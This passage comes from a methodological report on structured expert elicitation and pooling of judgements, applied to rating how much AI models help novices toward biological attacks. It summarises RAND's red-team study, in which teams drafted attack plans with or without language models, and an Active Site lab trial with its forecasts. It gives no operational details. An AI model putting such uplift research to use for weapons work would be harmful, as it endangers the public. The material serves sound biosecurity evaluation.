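After the private round, the facilitator reveals all the answers and the experts discuss their differences. They then make a joint judgement, which O'Hagan defines as what an imaginary "rational impartial observer" would reasonably believe after seeing their separate answers and listening to the discussion. Nobody has to give up their own opinion. The facilitator may ask for the probability that the true value lies above or below three chosen numbers, because experts who had to agree on a median might just haggle over the medians they had already given. Software then fits a probability distribution to the group's answers, and the experts check it and revise if necessary. O'Hagan says that in his experience no group has failed to agree this way.

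Such a record is reassuring only if the agreement is sound. O'Hagan warns of groupthink, in which a group seeking consensus keeps to ideas that everybody can accept and becomes overconfident. Groupthink is hard to rule out in the 2014 workshop, where the group put the chance of a rise above 4% at 20%, although only one of the five experts had privately given it less than 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had reasons for keeping the figure when challenged, but he admits that the written record omits the challenge and that readers will rightly wonder about it.

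These methods depend heavily on the facilitator, who has to draw out quiet members, restrain talkative ones and notice when agreement comes too easily. O'Hagan writes that the facilitator must have expertise in elicitation, but SHELF's developers suggest on their website that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
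|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Private ratings or estimates, usually with reasons | Private lowest, highest and best estimates, with a confidence level | Private plausible range, median and quartiles, after experts review a shared dossier |
| What happens between rounds | Experts read an anonymous summary of answers and reasons | Experts see a graph under codenames and hold a facilitated discussion | The facilitator reveals the answers and leads a discussion, usually face to face |
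| What comes out | Each expert's final answer, for the organisers to summarise or pool | The average of private second estimates, with a range | One probability distribution that the group has agreed on |
| Main biases it should reduce | Deference to status and to dominant voices | Anchoring, overconfidence and misread questions | Anchoring, availability and overconfidence |

### RAND's 2024 red-team study

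Organisers often mix these procedures. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, reports using a Delphi method, but its experts met face to face, and the lowest and highest scorers had to identify themselves. The study tested language models from summer 2023, so its result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. It is still a useful example of how a group arrives at ratings.

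Mouton and colleagues had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers, with each team writing a plan for one of four scenarios. Four randomly chosen teams could use only the internet, while the other eight could also use a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

Eight adjudicators, four experts in biology and four in security, judged how feasible each plan was. Each scored the part within their own field from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). They submitted their first scores before a two-day meeting. At the meeting, the expert who had given a plan its lowest score explained their reasoning first, followed by the expert who had given the highest. The others added any points not yet raised, and then everyone submitted a final score.

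To get one viability score for each plan, Mouton and colleagues took the geometric mean of its biological and operational feasibility:

viability = √(biological score × operational score).

The geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6.0, slightly below the ordinary average of 6.5. For scores of 1 and 5, it is 2.2, compared with an ordinary average of 3. The gap widens as the scores become more uneven. This is appropriate because a plan needs both parts to work, so a strong part can't make up for a very weak one.

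Plans written with a language model averaged 3.30, and those written with the internet alone averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). The p-value means that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Within the combined score, the plans written with a model scored 0.75 points lower on biological feasibility and 0.31 higher on operational feasibility, though neither difference was statistically significant.

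With so few teams, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. So the study found no evidence of uplift but could not rule out a moderate amount. Mouton and colleagues think differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably affected the scores more than access to a model did.

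Adjudication was associated with a larger change in scores than the models were. Mouton and colleagues report an average fall of more than 0.5 points, over twice the gap between the two groups of plans. They mention this because one extra team finished late, and only four adjudicators scored its plan, without the formal discussion. That plan's score of 5.24 was the highest of all, but the next highest was 5.11, so an average fall would have moved it out of first place.

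The fall has several possible explanations. The scale describes each score mainly by the flaws in a plan, so adjudicators may have learned of flaws they had missed when they discussed the plans. If so, the final scores were probably more accurate than the first ones. But the lowest scorer always spoke first, which may have led the others to lower their scores. Some adjudicators may also have yielded to a confident colleague, or might have lowered their scores on a second look even without discussion.

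The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't compare different ways of holding the discussion. Scores fell after discussion, but the study doesn't show whether they became more accurate, because nobody knows how the plans would have turned out.

If the discussion lowered every plan's score by the same amount, the comparison between the two groups would still be fair. But the shift would be a problem for a developer who uses a fixed cut-off, such as the 6 or 8 in the B3 pilot, because half a point can decide whether an item passes. Mouton and colleagues describe the changes as modest and note that the adjudicators mostly agreed from the start. They suggest that future panels work remotely and discuss only large differences. This would save time, but if discussion was uncovering real flaws, skipping it would tend to leave scores too high.

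### Known failings and the replies to them

All these procedures leave some pressure to conform. Delphi hides who gave each answer but still shows what most people answered. An expert who answered 2 and sees nearly everybody else at 4 may move up because of a good argument or just to match the others. Organisers can counter this by circulating reasons along with the numbers, as Saeri and colleagues did, though experts can still ignore the reasons. In IDEA, the second estimate is private, so people can listen to the discussion and then keep their original answer. O'Hagan advises SHELF organisers not to invite anyone who will naturally defer to another participant.

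O'Hagan still favours letting experts talk, because those who never meet lose the chance to share and debate their opinions. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence from a forecasting tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi made the answers more accurate. This is the best evidence for discussion here because the organisers could check the forecasts. But the tournament's forecasts were about geopolitical events, and discussion may not help as much when experts rate how useful a document would be to an attacker.

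Dropout can make a group seem to agree more than it does. Suppose five mechanics give scores of 2, 3, 7, 7 and 8, and the two lowest scorers then drop out. The remaining scores run from 7 to 8, and the average rises from 5.4 to 7.3, although nobody changed their mind. In the MIT study, 58 of the 272 experts, or 21%, did not complete all three rounds.

Hemming and colleagues exclude anyone who drops out after the first round from the final average. This keeps out answers that people never reconsidered, but it can't recover what those people would have said. A workshop keeps experts more engaged than weeks of email, but it costs more. Filling in experts' earlier answers for them, as Saeri and colleagues did, makes it easier to continue. Some researchers have also tried Delphi panels made up of language models, which don't drop out.

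The choice of experts affects the result. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 took part, and others signed up through a public form. They acknowledge that volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do. Participants also rated severity only for risks in their own fields, where their concern may be especially high, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. Having 272 participants does not remove this bias, because inviting more people in the same way repeats it.

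The choice of each expert matters more in a small group. Two of RAND's eight adjudicators worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, and the same two organisations supplied all the researchers who wrote the plans. Outsiders might have marked the plans differently, though this overlap does not show that the adjudicators were biased. O'Hagan recommends choosing people who will listen to others, and asking a distinguished expert with very fixed opinions to send in written comments instead of joining the group. This makes agreement easier, but the expert left out may be the only one who is right.

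The usual advice is to recruit a varied group of experts. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and recommendations from colleagues are poor predictors of who will judge well. Performance on closely related questions is a much better predictor, but organisers rarely have that information in advance. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting people who add variety, and publishing every expert's final estimate beside the average so that readers can see how much the experts still disagree.

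Finally, a group can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose five people's estimates of a beginner's chances differ but average the true 30%, as in the earlier example, and a persuasive member then brings everyone to 45%. All five now agree, but their average has gone from correct to 15 points too high. Under the consensus rule in the MIT study, this change would count as progress, because the rule measures only how close the answers are to one another. Saeri and colleagues do not claim that it shows more than agreement, and they write that their study exposed the experts' disagreements about severity without resolving them.

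There is little evidence on which procedure gives the most accurate answers. O'Hagan compares SHELF with Delphi and with Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their scores on test questions, and concludes that nobody can say which is best. A proper experiment would need many real experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, and questions whose answers later became known. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, which reviews guidelines for health care, likewise found that almost all the choices the guidelines recommend have little empirical support.

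O'Hagan defends structured procedures on the grounds that they apply what psychologists have learned about bias and leave a record that others can examine. These are good reasons to prefer them to informal discussion, but they do not show that the resulting estimates are accurate. Hemming and colleagues say that a structured procedure does not guarantee accuracy. When the true answer cannot be determined, they think the best available check is to give the experts carefully designed test questions.

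## How are separate judgements weighted and combined?

Experts' private answers may still differ widely at the end of a Delphi or IDEA exercise, but the developer usually wants one number, so the answers have to be combined, or pooled. Different pooling rules can give very different results from the same answers, especially for rare events.

### Averages, medians and odds

Suppose three mechanics estimate the chance that a washing machine will break down in its first week, and they answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 3.7%, the median gives 1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.03%. To calculate the last of these, the organisers convert the probabilities to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, then multiply 999, 99 and 9 and take the cube root, which is about 96.2. The pooled odds are therefore 1 to 96.2, which is a probability of 1/97.2, or 1.03%.

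The table shows what happens if one mechanic changes an answer.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17.0% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.10% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if any of the experts might be the one who is right and nobody can tell which. If each of the three mechanics has a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance of a breakdown is 3.7%. The mean of three estimates can never fall below a third of the highest, so a lone expert who sees a danger always has some influence, but an alarmist or someone who mistypes a number has just as much.

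The median protects against both because it does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. But like the outlier rule in the B3 pilot, it can hide a danger that only one expert has noticed.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who think in ratios, for whom 0.1% and 10% are equally far from 1%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, mention another argument for geometric averaging, that it is "externally Bayesian", meaning that new evidence has the same effect whether the experts account for it before pooling or the organisers do so afterwards. Suppose a test report triples everyone's odds. The geometric mean of odds triples either way, but the arithmetic mean becomes 9.4% if the mechanics update first and 10.3% if the organisers update the pooled figure. The geometric mean's weakness is that it is sensitive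 to very low answers. In the last row of the table, one mechanic's extremely low answer cuts the pooled estimate by a factor of ten, and an answer of exactly 0% would reduce it to zero.

Some forecasters also extremize, which means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Extremizing assumes that the experts have partly separate evidence. If five experts start at 50% and each moves to 70% because of a different piece of evidence, the combined evidence justifies a forecast of nearly 99%, but only 70% if they all read the same report.

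Extremizing also uses 50% as its starting point, which is a poor assumption for rare events. Raising the pooled odds in the first row to the power of 1.5 lowers the estimate from 1.03% to 0.11%. But suppose that only 0.1% of machines break down in their first week, and that three mechanics each find a different, unrelated warning sign in the same machine and raise their estimate to 1%. Their combined evidence implies a chance of about 51%, but extremizing would push the estimate below 1%.

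### Combining ranges

Experts who give ranges supply more information, but ranges are easy to combine badly. IDEA analysts average the lower limits and the upper limits separately, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call a common and rather severe mistake in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Suppose one mechanic is 90% sure that a repair will take between 0 and 1 hours, and another is 90% sure that it will take between 10 and 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6 hours, which both mechanics think is almost certainly wrong. The alternative is to average the probabilities that the mechanics give to each possible time, which preserves their disagreement because the resulting distribution covers both short and long repairs.

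Colson and Cooke report that averaged ranges were too inaccurate to pass a statistical test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 professional studies, while equally weighted averages of whole distributions failed in only one. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues offer some defence of averaging ranges, the simpler method, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. In their earlier study of the Great Barrier Reef, averaged ranges were often better calibrated than the median individual. This is weak support, though, because most individual experts are poorly calibrated.

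The same problem affects best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for a food-poisoning bacterium. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as using the median of their equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as when the combination was weighted by performance. Combining distributions with equal weights therefore cut the error by about a third, and weighting by performance cut it by about 39%. Most of the improvement came from combining distributions, which needs no test questions.

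Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that experts' errors on single-number forecasts are occasionally so large that the average forecast may never stabilize, and that adding more experts makes it worse. Larger and more varied panels do help when experts give probability distributions instead. The problem matters most for estimates of quantities that can run into the thousands or millions, and less for scores from 0 to 10, because the scale limits how large an error can be.

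### Cooke's Classical Model

All these rules treat the experts as equals. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A mechanic who gives 30, 50 and 70 minutes for a repair thinks there is a 5% chance it will take less than 30 minutes, a 50% chance it will take less than 50, and a 95% chance it will take less than 70.

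The three numbers create four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answer should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers. The appendix *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out how the analyst measures the gap between these expected shares, p, and the actual shares, s:

I(s, p) = sum over the four ranges of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

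This quantity is the relative entropy. It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. (A range that contains no answers adds nothing to the sum.) The analyst multiplies it by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions, and asks how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I(s, p)

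The chi-squared distribution is the standard approximation for chance variation of this kind. It has three degrees of freedom here because any three of the shares determine the fourth.

If an expert's 20 answers fall 6, 4, 4 and 6 across the four ranges, the shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the relative entropy is 2 × (0.3 × ln 6 + 0.2 × ln 0.444) = 0.751. Multiplying by 40 gives 30.0, and the chance of a value that large for a well-calibrated expert is about 0.0000014. The expert was supposed to miss two times in 20 but missed 12.

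| How 20 answers fall across the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.0000014 |
| 1, 15, 3, 1 | 0.03 |

The expert in the last row has the right number of misses but still scores badly because they routinely guess too high. The truth was below their median 16 times out of 20.

Cooke and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. If two experts are both perfectly calibrated, one's score will therefore be at least three times the other's about a third of the time, by chance alone. The score is useful for detecting very bad calibration, but it is a poor way to rank experts who are all fairly well calibrated.

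The second ingredient is the information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span of all the experts' answers, together with the true answer if it is known, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over this span:

information = sum over the four ranges of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of the span that the range takes up. If the span is 0 to 100 minutes, the mechanic who said 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55, and one who says 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15, roughly double the score for a range half as wide. The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions, and can use a logarithmic scale for quantities that vary by factors of ten or more.

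An expert's weight is then

weight = calibration × information, if calibration is at or above the cut-off; otherwise 0

and the analyst divides each weight by the total so that they add up to one. Suppose mechanic A has a calibration score of 0.62 and an information score of 0.55, B has 0.10 and 1.15, and C has 0.0000014 and 2. A gets about three-quarters of the weight, B gets about a quarter and C gets practically nothing, although C's ranges are the narrowest. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so calibration dominates.

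The pooled answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst usually tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the seed questions. With a cut-off of 0.2, mechanic A would get all the weight. In practice, one expert often does. According to the appendix, experts with zero weight, some of whom have good scores, aren't "rejected", because a smaller group already captures what they contribute. Even so, a developer who wanted a broad panel would get a result that depends on only one or a few experts.

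The cut-off also has a theoretical purpose, because with it experts can maximise their expected score over a long run of questions only by stating their true beliefs. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method also encourages honesty on each question. The long-run guarantee does not rule out dishonest answers in a short test. An expert with 20 questions might, for instance, deliberately give one or two absurd ranges to get the right number of misses.

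Giving calibration so much weight is also debatable. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, imagine two forecasters who give a probability of rain for each of 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives probabilities from 5% to 45% on days when it almost never rains, and from 55% to 95% on days when it almost always does. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, with 0.18 against 0.34 (lower is better). Nane and Cooke treat this as a fault in the Brier score, since the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do much better with the second forecaster. Similarly, a developer sorting documents into dangerous and harmless might reasonably prefer an expert who ranks them correctly to one whose percentages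 are accurate.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Only 140 of the 530 experts in 49 professional studies had calibration scores above 5%, and the best and worst scores in the same study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Cooke and colleagues tested whether such differences might be luck by shuffling the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the experts were interchangeable. Cooke and colleagues still estimate that the experts may have been interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

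It is harder to establish whether weighting by these differences improves the pooled answer. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but they scored both on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. This is called in-sample testing, and it makes performance weights look better than they would on new questions.

Clemen therefore removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the combined forecast on the question he had removed. Performance weights predicted better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least 9 studies about one time in five.

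Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question. A later example uses a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so both deserve equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then marks this forecast down because the removed toss was a tail. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much of Clemen's result the bias explains.

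Cooke instead split the seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues later tried every possible split in 62 studies. The more recent reviews use 80% of the questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them.

| Test | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke, same questions for weights and test | 32 of 33 studies |
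| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, each half predicts the other | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% predicts 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% predicts 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

The 49 studies in the last row include the 33 in the row above. If the two methods were equally good, a result of 42 or more out of 49 would have a probability of about one in five million. (Cooke gave a probability of 0.0012 for the half-and-half test, but that is the chance of 21 or more wins. For 20 or more it is about 0.005.)

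These tests are good evidence that performance weights usually score higher than equal weights on the Classical Model's own measure, which multiplies calibration by information. But the advantage is much smaller than in-sample testing suggests. In the 33 studies, the combined score with performance weights was typically 3.4 times the equal-weight score in-sample, but only 1.4 times with the 80% split. The advantage comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score on unseen questions than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54). A developer who cares most about avoiding overconfidence could therefore choose equal weights.

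Performance weights usually beat equal weights, but an organiser cannot count on this in a particular study. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights looked better in-sample but did worse out of sample, whatever the size of the split between training and test data. The method works best when the panel contains at least one very well-calibrated expert. Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights could improve the answers in their reef data but were not guaranteed to. Economists who combine forecasts have long found that theoretically optimal weights often do no better than a simple average, because the analyst has to estimate them from limited data.

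Recent work has mostly examined how to measure calibration. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, compared five measures on the same 49 studies. Four favoured performance weights, and the fifth overlooks some important biases. Rongen and colleagues also note that the chi-squared approximation is not very accurate with the usual number of seed questions, which is most often ten. With ten questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each of the outer ranges.

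Cooke or his co-authors produced much of this evidence, and all the reviews use studies designed for his method. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe questioned the benefits of weighting in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) and argued in a follow-up that only experiments would settle whether it is useful. Equal weighting remains a respectable default because it needs no seed questions and experts' errors partly cancel out. Hemming and colleagues report that most of the benefit comes with the first 5 to 12 people.

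### What could serve as a seed question about uplift?

To use performance weights for uplift, the organisers would need seed questions that test the right skill. Hemming and colleagues say a seed question should draw on the same knowledge as the real question. It should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert couldn't form a judgement, and ideally it should concern a future event. At least two people who know the subject should check it.

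Cooke and colleagues suggest that organisers start from the measurement they would make if they could. For example, organisers might give the washing machine manual to 100 beginners and count the successful repairs. Describing that experiment can lead them to similar ones that somebody has already run but not published, and they can turn the results into seed questions. This is easy for a manual, but the most similar experiments for weapons would be unethical.

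In one of the 49 studies, 12 experts estimated how people respond to different doses of biological agents, and in another, seven experts answered questions about terrorism. Both studies used ordinary seed questions, 12 in the first and ten in the second, and in both, performance weights did better than equal weights on the questions held back for testing. This suggests that the method can work with security topics. But although the 49 studies cover subjects from volcanoes to the price of food after Brexit, none examined how much a piece of knowledge helps somebody do a task.

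Controlled trials of AI assistance are a closer match. Parry and colleagues asked experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial of novices, and the predictions could later be checked against the actual results. But there are few such trials, and a handful of questions isn't enough to tell good experts from bad ones. Suppose an expert's answers to five seed questions fall 1, 1, 2 and 1 across the four ranges, so that 40% are misses instead of the expected 10%. The calibration score is still a respectable 0.33, whereas the same proportions over 20 questions would give 0.003.

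Even with enough questions, the weights might not carry over to scores out of ten, or even to a different task involving quantities. Nane and Cooke found only a weak link between how well calibrated experts' ranges were and how close their best estimates came to the truth, even on the same questions. The rank correlation between calibration and error was -0.25, where -1 would be a perfect link. The expert with the most accurate best estimates in each study typically had a calibration score of only 0.02.

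### Rewarding honest answers without knowing the truth

Other methods use no seed questions. One is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everybody else will answer. People score higher if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and if their own predictions are accurate.

Suppose people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra, but 60% say yes and 40% say no. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know the right answer expect many others to get it wrong. The average prediction might therefore be 75% yes and 25% no. "No" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, while "yes" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = -0.22.

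The theory assumes, among other things, a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs. Under its assumptions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect others to be honest too. A panel of five specialists is too small for the shares to mean much, and its members may start from very different beliefs. The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so it would not expose an error the whole panel shared.

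A related rule uses the same two questions to pick the "surprisingly popular" answer. In the example this is "no", which is correct although most people said yes. Prelec and two colleagues tested the rule in 2017 on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, and it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. In all of these tests, somebody already knew the right answer. The rule depends on a minority who know both the answer and that most people will get it wrong, and there may be no such minority for uplift towards a weapon.

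## How accurate are experts in biology?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how AI affects biological skills, ran a randomized trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without language models. Before the results were in, 77 people forecast them. Comparing these forecasts with the results is the most direct test of expert judgement about uplift, although it covers a single trial and the experts forecast percentages instead of giving scores out of ten.

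### The trial and its forecasters

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but no written procedures, and they could not ask anyone for help. They attempted five tasks, and the main outcome was how many people completed the three core ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

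Five people with only the internet and four people with models completed all three core tasks. Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, had asked for forecasts of the percentage who would complete all three, with and without models. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Who | Number of people | Internet only | Internet and models |
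|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the error in the last column. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, a trial of this size would have produced four or fewer successes about one time in a million. At the 16% that superforecasters predicted, it would have done so about one time in 300. The forecast for the internet-only group was much more accurate. With a true rate of 12%, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed about 9% of the time, so chance could explain that error.

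The forecasts look different when judged on uplift, the comparison between the two columns. The overall medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, the superforecasters' medians imply 2.0 and the virologists' only 1.3. These figures are rough because the two medians in a row may come from different people. The observed ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three forecasts. Measured as a difference, the overall medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, the virologists' 10 and the superforecasters' 8. An interval calculated from the published counts runs from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better, so all three forecasts were above it, though the superforecasters' only slightly.

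The virologists were therefore most wrong about the baseline. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with ordinary internet access, more than four times the actual share. Like the mechanics who found the repair manual clear, they may have forgotten how much a beginner does not know, though Parry and colleagues did not test this explanation. Such a mistake could distort a rating in either direction. An expert who thinks beginners can manage without a document will underrate how much it helps them, and one who thinks beginners can follow any clear document will overrate it.

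### Were the superforecasters really better?

For both percentages, Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, and the virologists with everyone else. None of the four differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.065 to 0.727). They used t-tests, which compare averages, so a few extreme answers could have hidden a real difference between typical members of the groups.

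Parry and colleagues also repeatedly drew new random samples from the forecasters to see how much the order of the groups depended on who took part. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists had the highest, which is moderate support for that order.

In a footnote, Parry and colleagues look at the 15 people who were most accurate on 12 questions whose answers had become known. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If the groups had been equally good, the chance of finding no virologist among the 15 would have been about 1.5%. That figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is because, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, the cut-off at 15 people was arbitrary. But the result still suggests that the virologists' poor showing was not just an accident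 of which 17 people answered.

These checks cannot correct for the fact that everybody forecast the same trial. If the novices had been much more capable, the high forecasts would have been the most accurate and the virologists might have ranked first. Resampling the forecasters shows how much the result depends on who took part, but more trials would be needed to show how much it depends on the trial being forecast.

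### Why the forecasts were too high

Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, were further from the actual result than the median forecaster. When they calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and they knew exactly what the tasks were, so unfamiliarity with the trial can't fully explain the errors.

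Part of the overestimate may come from compounding errors, because a participant had to complete all three core tasks. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, which they were not, an overall success rate of 27% would require a 65% chance on each task, and a rate of 5.2% would require 37%. An expert who estimated 65% instead of 37% for each task would therefore overestimate overall success about fivefold. Someone rating a single document could make a similar error by assuming the remaining steps will go smoothly.

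The designers also misjudged which tasks were hard. They expected novices to struggle with one basic task because people traditionally learn it by practicing with a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Other tasks proved much harder than expected. This is a problem for anyone who rates knowledge by how much hands-on skill a task needs, because the specialists in this study misjudged that too.

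Participants misjudged the models as well. Between weeks two and eight, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task where Hong and colleagues had enough successes to check.

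### What the trial could have missed

The trial's result, four successes with models and five without, is weak evidence about moderate uplift. Two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes this point in its plain summary of the trial and concludes only that a large effect is unlikely. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

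There was some evidence that the models helped. In one core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But because this second comparison selects people by attendance, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike.

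Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and people with models completed 21 of these at a higher rate than people without them. This is much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated the benefit for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is best read as a guess at what a larger trial might find.

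If that guess is right, the virologists' implied ratio of 1.3 was quite a good estimate of uplift, although their forecasts of how many people would succeed were the worst of all. So the question a developer asks affects which experts appear accurate.

In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, one of the trial's authors says it is not yet clear whether such trials overstate or understate how much models help people in the real world. Participants may have been slow to learn to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which people working alone would have to obtain. The author still considers the trial very informative, partly because it helped establish a baseline for novices' ability, which had been a major point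 of disagreement.

### What the forecasters concluded about risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

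The forecasters had already treated novices in a laboratory as only one part of the risk, which helps explain why the fall was only a third even though the success rate with models was a fifth of what people had expected. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models and 5% of those without succeeded, they raised the median only to 0.7%. Imagining a success rate of 50% raised it to 1.3%.

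The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so the survey can't show how much of the shift came from evidence rather than conformity. Delphi has the same problem. Nobody can yet check whether the narrower range of estimates is more accurate.

### A benchmark that fell years early

An earlier survey erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The researchers asked participants to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and then how that risk would change if language models reached certain levels of ability.

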